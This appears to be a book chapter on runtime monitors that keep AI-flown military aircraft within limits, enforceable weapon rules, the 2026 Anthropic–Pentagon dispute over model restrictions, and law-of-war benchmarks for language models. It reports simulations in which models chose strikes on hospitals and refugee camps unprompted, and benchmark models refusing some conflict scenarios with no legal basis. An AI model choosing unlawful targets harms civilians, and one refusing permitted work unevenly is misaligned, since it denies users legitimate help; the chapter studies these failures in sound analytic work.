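ETHAN's developers could prove things about its decisions because the program stores its beliefs and plans explicitly. A neural network that has learned to fly a fighter doesn't, so engineers can prove little about what it will do. They can still let it fly if a runtime monitor takes control before the aircraft crosses a limit. The monitor is a simple program that they have verified separately, so the guarantee that the aircraft will stay within the limit doesn't depend on the network.

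Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) compares it to always having a plan B.

### How the monitor takes over

A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A backup controller can do only something simple, such as circling, but engineers have verified that it does this reliably. The monitor measures position, speed and other quantities many times a second, and switches control to the backup when the measurements meet the conditions set by a switching rule. The rule depends on a set of safe states, from which the backup can always keep the aircraft within its limits.

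Airliners already use a form of runtime monitoring. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second controller, based on the simpler control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

A permitted state is unsafe if the system can no longer avoid breaking a rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second each second, it needs about 125 metres to stop, so the monitor must start braking at least that far from the wall.

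More formally, let *C* be the set of permitted states and *x*(*t*) the aircraft's state at time *t*. A set *S* within *C* is safe if, under the backup controller:

*x*(*t*₀) ∈ *S* → *x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for all *t* ≥ *t*₀

The monitor switches to the backup controller just before the aircraft would leave *S*. The backup then keeps the aircraft in *S*, and therefore within its limits. This holds whatever the complex controller commands, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

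The argument assumes that the measurements are right, that the complex controller cannot bypass the switch, and that the aircraft behaves like the engineers' model of it. Hobbs and colleagues also don't regard runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the complex controller. A network that kept heading for the boundary would leave the aircraft circling safely but unable to carry out its mission.

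The standard for this architecture on uncrewed aircraft is ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021). *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the standard's requirements based on a late draft. Designers must build the monitor, the switch and the backup to the level of assurance that the complex controller's job would normally demand. They must also check incoming data before the monitor uses it. Every condition in which the complex controller may operate requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid flight in that condition.

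### Turning back before the line

A no-fly boundary shows how engineers work out when to switch. Suppose a drone is flying straight at the boundary at 50 metres per second, and its backup controller banks it at 45 degrees and circles. The radius of the turn depends on the speed *v*, the bank angle *φ* and gravity *g*:

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*) = 50² / (9.81 × 1) ≈ 255 m

The drone gets 255 metres closer to the line before it is flying parallel to it. If the monitor and the controls take half a second to react, that adds 25 metres. The drone's estimate of its position may also be wrong by 20 metres:

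255 + 25 + 20 = 300 m

The monitor must therefore act about 300 metres before the line. It can wait longer if the drone approaches at a shallow angle. At 30 degrees to the line, about 67 metres is enough. A monitor that always acted at 300 metres would be easier to verify, but it would interrupt many harmless flights.

A round zone also requires less room, because the drone can turn past it. If a drone flew straight at a hospital with a 300-metre zone around it, the monitor could wait to intervene until the drone was about 240 metres from the zone's edge.

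These figures assume still air and an instant roll into the turn. A wind of 10 metres per second blowing towards the line increases the required distance from 300 to about 390 metres. Even that is enough only for the first lap, because a drone that holds the same bank angle drifts about 320 metres closer to the line with each 32-second circle and would cross it on the second. The states that the engineers called safe are therefore safe only if the backup controller corrects for the wind.

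Speed matters even more, because the turn radius grows with the square of speed. A jet flying at 250 metres per second with the same bank angle has a turn radius of about 6.5 kilometres. It can bank more steeply to tighten the turn, but a small no-fly zone is still much harder to enforce on a fast aircraft.

Jamming can increase the last term in the sum, the position error. If the error rose from 20 to 500 metres, the monitor would have to act 780 metres before the line. A monitor can make this adjustment if it detects the jamming. False navigation signals that look genuine are more dangerous, because the monitor may keep using a wrong position.

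A no-fly zone also limits only where the aircraft goes. It largely enforces the hospital rule on a loitering munition, which has to reach whatever it hits. An aircraft with missiles can fire into the zone from outside, so it needs another monitor that checks the aim point before release.

### The F-16 and the X-62A

The best-known runtime monitor in military aviation is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014 to protect their human pilots. It calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

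Hobbs and colleagues describe how the system saved a student pilot in May 2016. He lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, the aircraft would have hit the ground in about three more seconds.

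A system that intervened much earlier would have annoyed pilots who fly low on purpose, and they might have switched it off. The 2016 case is strong evidence that a monitor can work in service when a trained person has failed, but a single rescue does not show how often the system misses a danger or intervenes when there is none.

Machine learning agents have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the U.S. Air Force uses for experiments. According to the Air Force, the agents fought mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, and the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they could have collided in just over a second.

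The developers could change so much so quickly partly because they left the existing safety monitors alone. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, remained unchanged when the AI was installed. The tests also had strict rules for breaking off an engagement, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, according to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*.

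Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that Ryan Hefron, who managed the dogfighting project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, declined to say who won the first dogfights, citing classification. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well the AI fought. That hardly matters for the safety argument, which would depend much more on how often the safety trips had to intervene.

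Later tests on the same aircraft checked a more refined software guard, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly. In September 2024, it passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. This is encouraging, but even if the test points were independent and typical of normal use, the results would rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent.

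The pilot in those tests was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested related software with a neural network as the pilot, but in a simulation of the X-62A. The guard kept the simulated aircraft within its boundaries after the researchers tuned the settings. The two studies make it plausible that a guard could work with a learned pilot on a real aircraft, but neither tested that combination.

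Test aircraft also have the protection of a safety pilot, while the software on an uncrewed aircraft has to work without one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly in formation with another aircraft. A runtime monitor was the main defence against collisions, the safety trips would act if it failed, and the safety pilot could take control at any time.

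### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is now buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), jet drones that accompany crewed fighters. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the service has ordered production of two models, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032. In early December 2026, four of the prototypes flew to Florida for their first large exercise.

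The software has two layers. "Flight autonomy" handles basic flying and safety, while "mission autonomy" works out how to carry out a pilot's instructions. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a common standard owned by the Air Force, defines how the layers connect. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, this lets the Air Force update the mission software frequently without risking the aircraft's airworthiness. As with runtime assurance, if the trusted layer can handle any command, nobody has to verify each new version of the layer above it.

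Flights in 2026 tested the connection. In February, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew General Atomics' prototype for more than four hours, following commands from an operator on the ground, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). On 24 February, Anduril's prototype flew test tasks with Shield AI's Hivemind software, then switched to Anduril's own Lattice in mid-air and repeated them. In April, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched among three companies' programs during a three-hour flight, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026).

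These flights are good evidence that the Air Force can replace the mission software without redesigning the aircraft. They are much weaker evidence of compliance with a code of conduct, because the companies reported which tasks were completed but not whether a monitor had to enforce any rule.

Switching mission software in mid-air can also remove a rule. If the hospital rule were part of one company's software but not a competitor's, it would stop applying when the aircraft changed to the competitor's program. To survive the change, the rule has to be in the trusted layer or in a separate monitor between the mission software and the weapon.

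Some of the mission software has its own monitors. In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), Gerald Mako describes Hivemind's "Multi-Monitor Runtime Assurance" as aligned with the ASTM standard. Several independent monitors keep the AI within set limits and produce logs for later inspection. "Aligned with" is a weaker claim than an independent finding of conformity. Mako doesn't list the limits, so it is unclear whether any of them concerns the use of weapons.

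The trusted layer can fail too. On 6 April 2026, a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that this software was supposed to keep the aircraft within its limits.

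The company's standard autopilot had flown almost 700,000 times, but the new one, designed for hard manoeuvres, had flown only about 43 times. Even 43 flights without a crash would have ruled out only crash rates above about 7 per cent per flight. A guard this new needs strong evidence from analysis and simulation because its flight record is still too short to provide much.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, said the response to the crash validated the Air Force's decision to accept risk in testing instead of in operations, Breaking Defense reported. That is reasonable, since the test found the fault before the aircraft entered service. But the Air Force planned to update the mission software often, assuming that the layer below it was dependable.

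Runtime monitoring is harder when several aircraft fly together. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for long-range air combat. If two drones fly side by side towards a boundary and both backup controllers respond with a left turn, the drone on the right turns towards the other. Engineers therefore have to verify that the backup manoeuvres are safe together.

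### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce a rule only if the aircraft can measure whether it is about to break that rule. The table sorts some typical rules on this basis.

| Rule | What the monitor can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within an area | Position | False navigation signals or an outdated map |
| Attack only during a set period | Time | The situation changes before the period ends |
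| Stay above a minimum altitude | Altitude | A faulty sensor or wrong terrain data |
| Do not attack without a working link | Time since the last valid message | Messages arrive, but the video is frozen |
| Release weapons only with human consent | A valid consent message | The person approved without looking properly |
| Do not attack civilians | Only a classifier's label | The label is wrong |
| Do not cause excessive harm | Only an estimate and a limit that people entered | The estimate or the limit is wrong |

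For the first five rules, engineers can verify the check and state how accurate the sensors must be. The last two depend on facts and judgements that no sensor measures directly, so a monitor must rely on a classifier's labels and people's estimates, as Arkin's governor did.

Mako suggests that runtime limits could help commanders evaluate whether expected civilian harm remains proportionate. A minimum altitude helps little with this, but limits on area and time reduce what a commander has to assess. If a monitor confines attacks to a two-kilometre square for half an hour, the commander needs to know who will be in that square then. The commander still has to judge proportionality, but the task is more manageable.

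Human consent to weapon release is the most important measurable rule for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", and that the aircraft carries out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These descriptions are compatible if the pilot approves one target and the aircraft handles the timing, but would be harder to reconcile if the pilot could approve an area and a type of target and leave the choice of target to the software.

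A monitor needs a precise definition of consent. The definition could require a signed message that names the weapon and the target and expires after a few seconds. Without an expiry time, a missile might hit a truck 20 seconds after a pilot approved the attack. If the truck was 600 metres from a hospital at the time of approval and travelling towards it at 15 metres per second, it would be only 300 metres away when the missile hit. The monitor could cancel the consent if the target had moved too far, provided that the sensors were still tracking the right truck.

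Both CCA models have fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported the General Atomics aircraft's test on 1 December. Such tests can show that the weapon stays on the aircraft until the aircraft receives consent, but not whether the pilot would have recognised an airliner if one had been there instead of the digital target.

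### When nobody agrees on the safe option

Runtime assurance works well for flying because people usually agree on the fallback. Circling or pulling up is better than a crash. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it comes down before reaching a populated one.

Holding fire is the obvious fallback for a weapon, but it isn't always safe. Suppose an armed drone is the only support for a surrounded patrol, and its data link fails ten seconds before it releases a missile in an attack the pilot has approved. Soldiers may die if the monitor aborts the attack, but if the drone goes ahead, nobody can call off the missile if a family runs out of the building.

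If the drone must both protect the patrol and hold fire without a link, it may have no safe state to return to. No switching rule can solve this problem. The tools for checking SLEEC rules could reveal the conflict before deployment, but people would still have to decide which rule takes priority.

The ASTM standard leaves that decision to designers, who must provide a clear order of priority for when several monitors recommend different fallbacks. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on the problem. In the research that led to the standard, NASA researchers gave their software a "moral compass", with rules for when safety should take priority over the mission and human life over the aircraft. These priorities suit a civilian drone, which can crash in an empty field to avoid a crowd, but they don't settle the case of the patrol, where human lives are at stake whichever option the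 drone takes.

One reason to make holding fire the default is that the law seldom requires an attack, so an abort will rarely break the rules on targeting, while an attack that nobody can cancel might. An abort is also sometimes reversible, because the drone can try again if the link returns, or another aircraft can take over. But a patrol that needs the strike may not survive the delay, and an enemy can trigger the abort with a jammer, as it can with loitering munitions.

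False alarms are another drawback of monitors. Suppose a monitor checks one limit ten times a second and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. Over a four-hour flight, the chance of at least one would be about 13 per cent if the checks were independent. With 200 such limits, like those on the X-62A, there would be about 29 false alarms per flight. Designers can require several bad readings in a row before the monitor acts, but this delays its response and so requires a larger safety margin. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), an earlier design called Neural Simplex reduces unnecessary switching by letting the backup controller pass limited information to the complex one.

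A commander could choose the fallback before each mission from a short list that engineers have verified. For most missions, the fallback might be to abort. If the drone was supporting a surrounded patrol, the commander might allow it to complete an approved attack if the link failed less than ten seconds before release and the target had not moved. The monitor can check both conditions, and an investigator can see who chose them. But the commander would accept in advance that nobody could cancel the attack after the link failed.

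The monitor also needs a rule for what to do when the link returns. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return control to the complex controller as soon as the aircraft is safe from those that wait for a specified release condition. Returning control immediately is convenient for flying, but with a weapon it could put an old approval back into effect after the situation on the ground had changed. The release condition should therefore include new consent from the pilot.

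## Language models on military networks: contract terms and trained refusals

A runtime monitor can enforce a minimum altitude because the aircraft can measure its altitude. It is much harder to enforce rules on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in words. Such a model can affect an attack without controlling any weapon, for example by summarising the intelligence on a building, suggesting the building as a target and drafting the order to strike it.

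Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the US military's uses of the company's Claude models (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, disputed who may limit such uses. Court papers from the dispute describe how the limits worked in much more detail than suppliers and armed forces usually publish.

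### The two exclusions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

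Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He considered today's models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person, though he thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted. His objection to surveillance was mainly about values. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, a capability he thought the law did not yet adequately address.

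In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of sensitive procurement, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

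Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and signed a formal version on 3 March.

The government's main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to an exclusion. If that is accurate, his objection was reasonable, because a commander may not have time to call a supplier. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had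 sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" on a draft contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two procurement laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the first law.

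Her ruling also addressed Michael's technical fear. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not see the department's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, so to update it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before operational use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

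The case about the second law went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to block that designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference with the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

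On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude performing functions the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

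The two courts disagreed about the law, but their statements about the technology are compatible. A supplier that cannot change a deployed model can still train the next one to refuse certain tasks. The same refusal could be a safeguard or sabotage, depending on whether the customer knows about it and has accepted it. A supplier that builds in a rule therefore has good reason to disclose it and let the customer test it.

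### OpenAI's terms for classified work

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two resemble Anthropic's exclusions, but the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and describes the limits largely by referring to existing rules.

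For example, the model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause prohibits nothing in cases where no rule requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. In the wording OpenAI published, however, the sentence on testing cites a dated version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The sentence on human control has no date, so the department's lawyers could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

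An amendment of 2 March more specifically prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. The ban covers much of what worried Amodei.

OpenAI also relies on delivering the model only through the cloud, with safeguards that it runs itself. These include classifiers, which are smaller programs that check for forbidden uses and that OpenAI can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and its cleared safety researchers also take part.

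According to OpenAI, running its models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device itself. This is true of a drone that has to find targets while an enemy is jamming its data link. But a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a data centre. Running the model in the cloud makes such a weapon dependent on its link and gives OpenAI a chance to notice this use, but the classifiers and the contract would have to prevent it.

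### The June memorandum

On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum also requires an update to the directive on autonomous weapons.

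In Freedberg (2026), *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Jack Shanahan both traced the memorandum to the Anthropic dispute. Freedberg also notes that the waivers leave room for Anthropic's Mythos model, which the National Security Agency was using.

The memorandum keeps the code of conduct in place. It requires AI systems to comply with law and policy, calls for rigorous testing and holds commanders accountable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center doubts these commitments and says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

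Taken literally, the rule against outside control fits OpenAI's arrangement less well than Anthropic's. A company that runs the safeguards around a cloud model may be able to block a request, but Anthropic could not block requests to a deployed Claude Gov. The memorandum does not mention filters, though an agency could perhaps reconcile them with the rule by approving in advance what they may block.

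### Clause, policy, training and filter

These arrangements implement a rule in four different ways, all of which newspapers often call "guardrails". The table compares them on an isolated network, one with no connection to the supplier.

| Way to hold the rule | Who can change it | On an isolated network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Both parties together | Binds the customer, but the supplier cannot see a breach | The signed text, plus any records the customer keeps |
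| Usage policy | The supplier, as far as the contract allows | Same as a clause | The policy text, plus any records the customer keeps |
| Trained refusal | Whoever trains the model | Works without a connection | Test results and the customer's logs |
| Supplier's filters or staff | The supplier, if the customer gives it access | Works only if the customer hosts the filter or admits the staff | Flagged requests and staff reports |

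Suppose a supplier wants to prevent its model from planning attacks within 300 metres of a hospital. A contract clause can commit the customer not to use the model this way. If planners break that commitment on an isolated network, the supplier will learn of it only if someone tells it. Even then, the remedy is to terminate the contract, as OpenAI notes about its own. Termination may deter future breaches, but it comes too late to protect the hospital.

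A usage policy adds little protection beyond a contract clause, because it too binds the customer only through a contract. The department obtained Claude Gov through partner companies, which had agreed to Anthropic's policy. The California court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically. A usage policy differs from a clause mainly in that the supplier normally writes it alone and can revise it for many customers at once.

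A trained refusal comes closest to built-in compliance, because it is part of the model wherever the model is used. It can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government on a version that suited the agency's mission. On an isolated military network, a correction like this could take much longer, because someone has to train, test and install a replacement. The supplier also isn't always the company that originally trained the model. Scale AI, for example, adapted Meta's openly available Llama 3 for defence planning.

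Filters are easier to change, and they can keep a record of each request they flag, but someone has to read that record. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. The monitor may still be useful, because government inspectors could use such scores to investigate a suspected breach, but it gives the supplier and the public nothing to check.

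### Ninety simulated crises

Testers have to put models in situations where the law matters to find out how much protection training provides. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 run simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, copies of one model governed six fictional nations for 14 turns. A nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

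Drinkall counted five of the actions, all strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp, as breaches of the principle of distinction. Another five were strikes on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations. These strikes may be lawful, depending on the circumstances. He gave each of the ten actions a casualty value by averaging the casualties from three historical attacks. A bridge, for example, was assigned 5 and a hospital 210. He used these values to calculate the average harm per strike and the worst strike in each simulation.

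| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

With only 30 simulations per model, the averages are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Llama's civilian strikes runs from 2.03 to 4.91, and only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant. Neither the differences in dual-use strikes nor those between regions were significant. Across all three models, the average casualty value per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

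Gemini chose 27 civilian strikes, all in five simulations, an average of 5.4 in each. Llama chose 104 across 20 simulations, an average of 5.2. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they started attacking civilians, and much less in how many strikes they chose once they had started. The repeated strikes may have been retaliation between the simulated nations. A test that asks a model isolated questions could easily miss this repetition.

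Drinkall warns that the results do not predict how models adapted for military use would behave. The casualty values are also rough, and no officer or lawyer reviewed the strikes before they took effect. The study does show that a model can choose clearly unlawful targets without anyone ordering it to.

### Tests of newer models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked each model to recommend a course of action. Experts in military law wrote checklists for judging whether the recommendations were lawful.

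Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the places where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 per cent. Three large open models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent and often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

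The scores may be biased because the three language models that applied the checklists included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which were also among the models tested. The checklists reduce this risk but don't remove it, so the small differences among the top scores are not very informative. Bias probably can't explain the wider gap between large and small models.

Refusals were a poor guide to lawfulness. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent, yet Claude complied with the law more often. The three commercial models refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict. None of the nine models refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. Nothing in the law of armed conflict justifies that difference. Li and colleagues think the refusals reflect filters for politically sensitive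 subjects.

Models that recognised more of the legal constraints also complied more often, which suggests that violations usually began when a model overlooked a constraint. Arkin's governor has a similar weakness, since it can apply a prohibition that protects a hospital only if its software has recognised the hospital.

The results for small models are especially relevant to weapons, which may have to work without a data link. Engineers can compress a model to save memory by storing its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama 3.2 3B from 16 bits per number to four, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. A test of the full model is therefore weak evidence of how the compressed one will behave, and a certificate would have to name the exact version. Even compressed, the small models took 17 to 20 seconds on average to decide, far too long for a munition in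 its final dive.

### Why training gives statistics and no proof

Engineers can prove what a coded hospital rule does, but a trained model has no line of code that states the rule. A proof would also need a precise property, and "the model never recommends an unlawful attack" is not precise enough because people have to judge whether an attack is unlawful.

Testing a language model on every possible input is also impossible. The consequence engine in Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's robot had 65,536 cases, so a model checker could cover them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test.

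Testers therefore have to rely on samples, and a model that does well on historical battles may do worse in a new kind of war or when an enemy plants misleading reports. Its answers can also vary when testers repeat the same question. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) found high variation between repeated runs, along with accuracy of about 50 to 57 per cent for leading models. That benchmark covers the human right to water, not armed conflict, but it also tests legal reasoning.

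A good average may not be enough either. If a model broke the law in 8 per cent of its recommendations, independently each time, the chance of at least one violation in ten would be:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

The clusters Drinkall found suggest that violations aren't independent. The chance of getting through ten decisions without a violation would then be higher than if they were independent, but the violations that did occur would come one after another.

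Statistical evidence can be good enough for many uses. If a model only summarises reports and an analyst checks the summaries against the originals, its mistakes may be tolerable. For drafting strike plans, it is safer to have a separate monitor apply the measurable rules, so that the hospital rule no longer depends on what the model has learned. Proportionality would still depend on the model's tendencies and a person's judgement.

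### Who should set the limits

As part of Anthropic's case, Amodei told the department that the company based its proposed limits on its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and was not second-guessing the department's military expertise. A supplier that has trained and tested a model probably knows many weaknesses that a new customer would miss. The benchmarks also support his claim that the models of early 2026 were not reliable enough to attack targets on their own.

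But a supplier knows less about how the military will use the model, particularly if it cannot see the prompts. The uneven refusals in *WARBENCH* also suggest that suppliers don't always place limits where the law or the danger requires them.

Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting, but insisted that no supplier could have a veto over the department. The government's case is that elected leaders, unlike company executives, answer to voters and courts for the use of force. If every supplier wrote its own rules, the limits on an operation might also depend on which model the planners used. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and described the two exclusions as limits on broad areas of use.

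An "all lawful uses" term settles whether the department has the authority to use a model in a given way, but a use that is lawful in principle can still go wrong because the model cannot do the job. The law also leaves much to policies that the department writes itself, so a promise to obey those policies limits the department less than it may appear to.

The exclusion of autonomous weapons is easier to resolve than the exclusion of surveillance, because Amodei based it largely on reliability. Better test results could in principle remove that objection, and the department could commission the tests. How much surveillance a democracy should allow is a matter for legislators, since no test can settle it. Both sides accepted that a company can still decline to sell a product for surveillance and that the department can buy from someone else.

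To address reliability, a supplier could state the operating conditions in which it has tested its model and give the department the results, as manufacturers do for other military equipment. The department could then run its own tests and decide whether to use the model outside those conditions. The supplier would have no veto, but if an attack went wrong, investigators could establish what the department had known about the model and who had decided to use it anyway.

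## Legal review of new weapons under Article 36 and US policy

A supplier can tell a state how it tested a model, but international law leaves the state to decide whether an attack that uses the model would be lawful. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state may not field a weapon whose use would be prohibited in all circumstances, and it must restrict the use of one that would be prohibited only in some.

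*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that the review covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. It does not assess whether the weapon is efficient, worth its price or consistent with the state's ethical principles. A weapon could therefore fail an ethics checklist like the one Airbus tried out and still pass its legal review.

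### Who carries out reviews

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Some others may review them without disclosing it, though a study he quotes found that the vast majority have no procedure for doing so.

The United States and Israel never joined the Protocol, yet both review new weapons. The US does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it even though it is not a party to the Protocol. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a general legal duty. In its own view, either government could therefore relax its procedure without breaking international law.

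The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagrees, arguing that the duty to review also follows from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges every state "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan accepts this but thinks the resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it requires a review only before a weapon enters service and only for compliance with humanitarian law.

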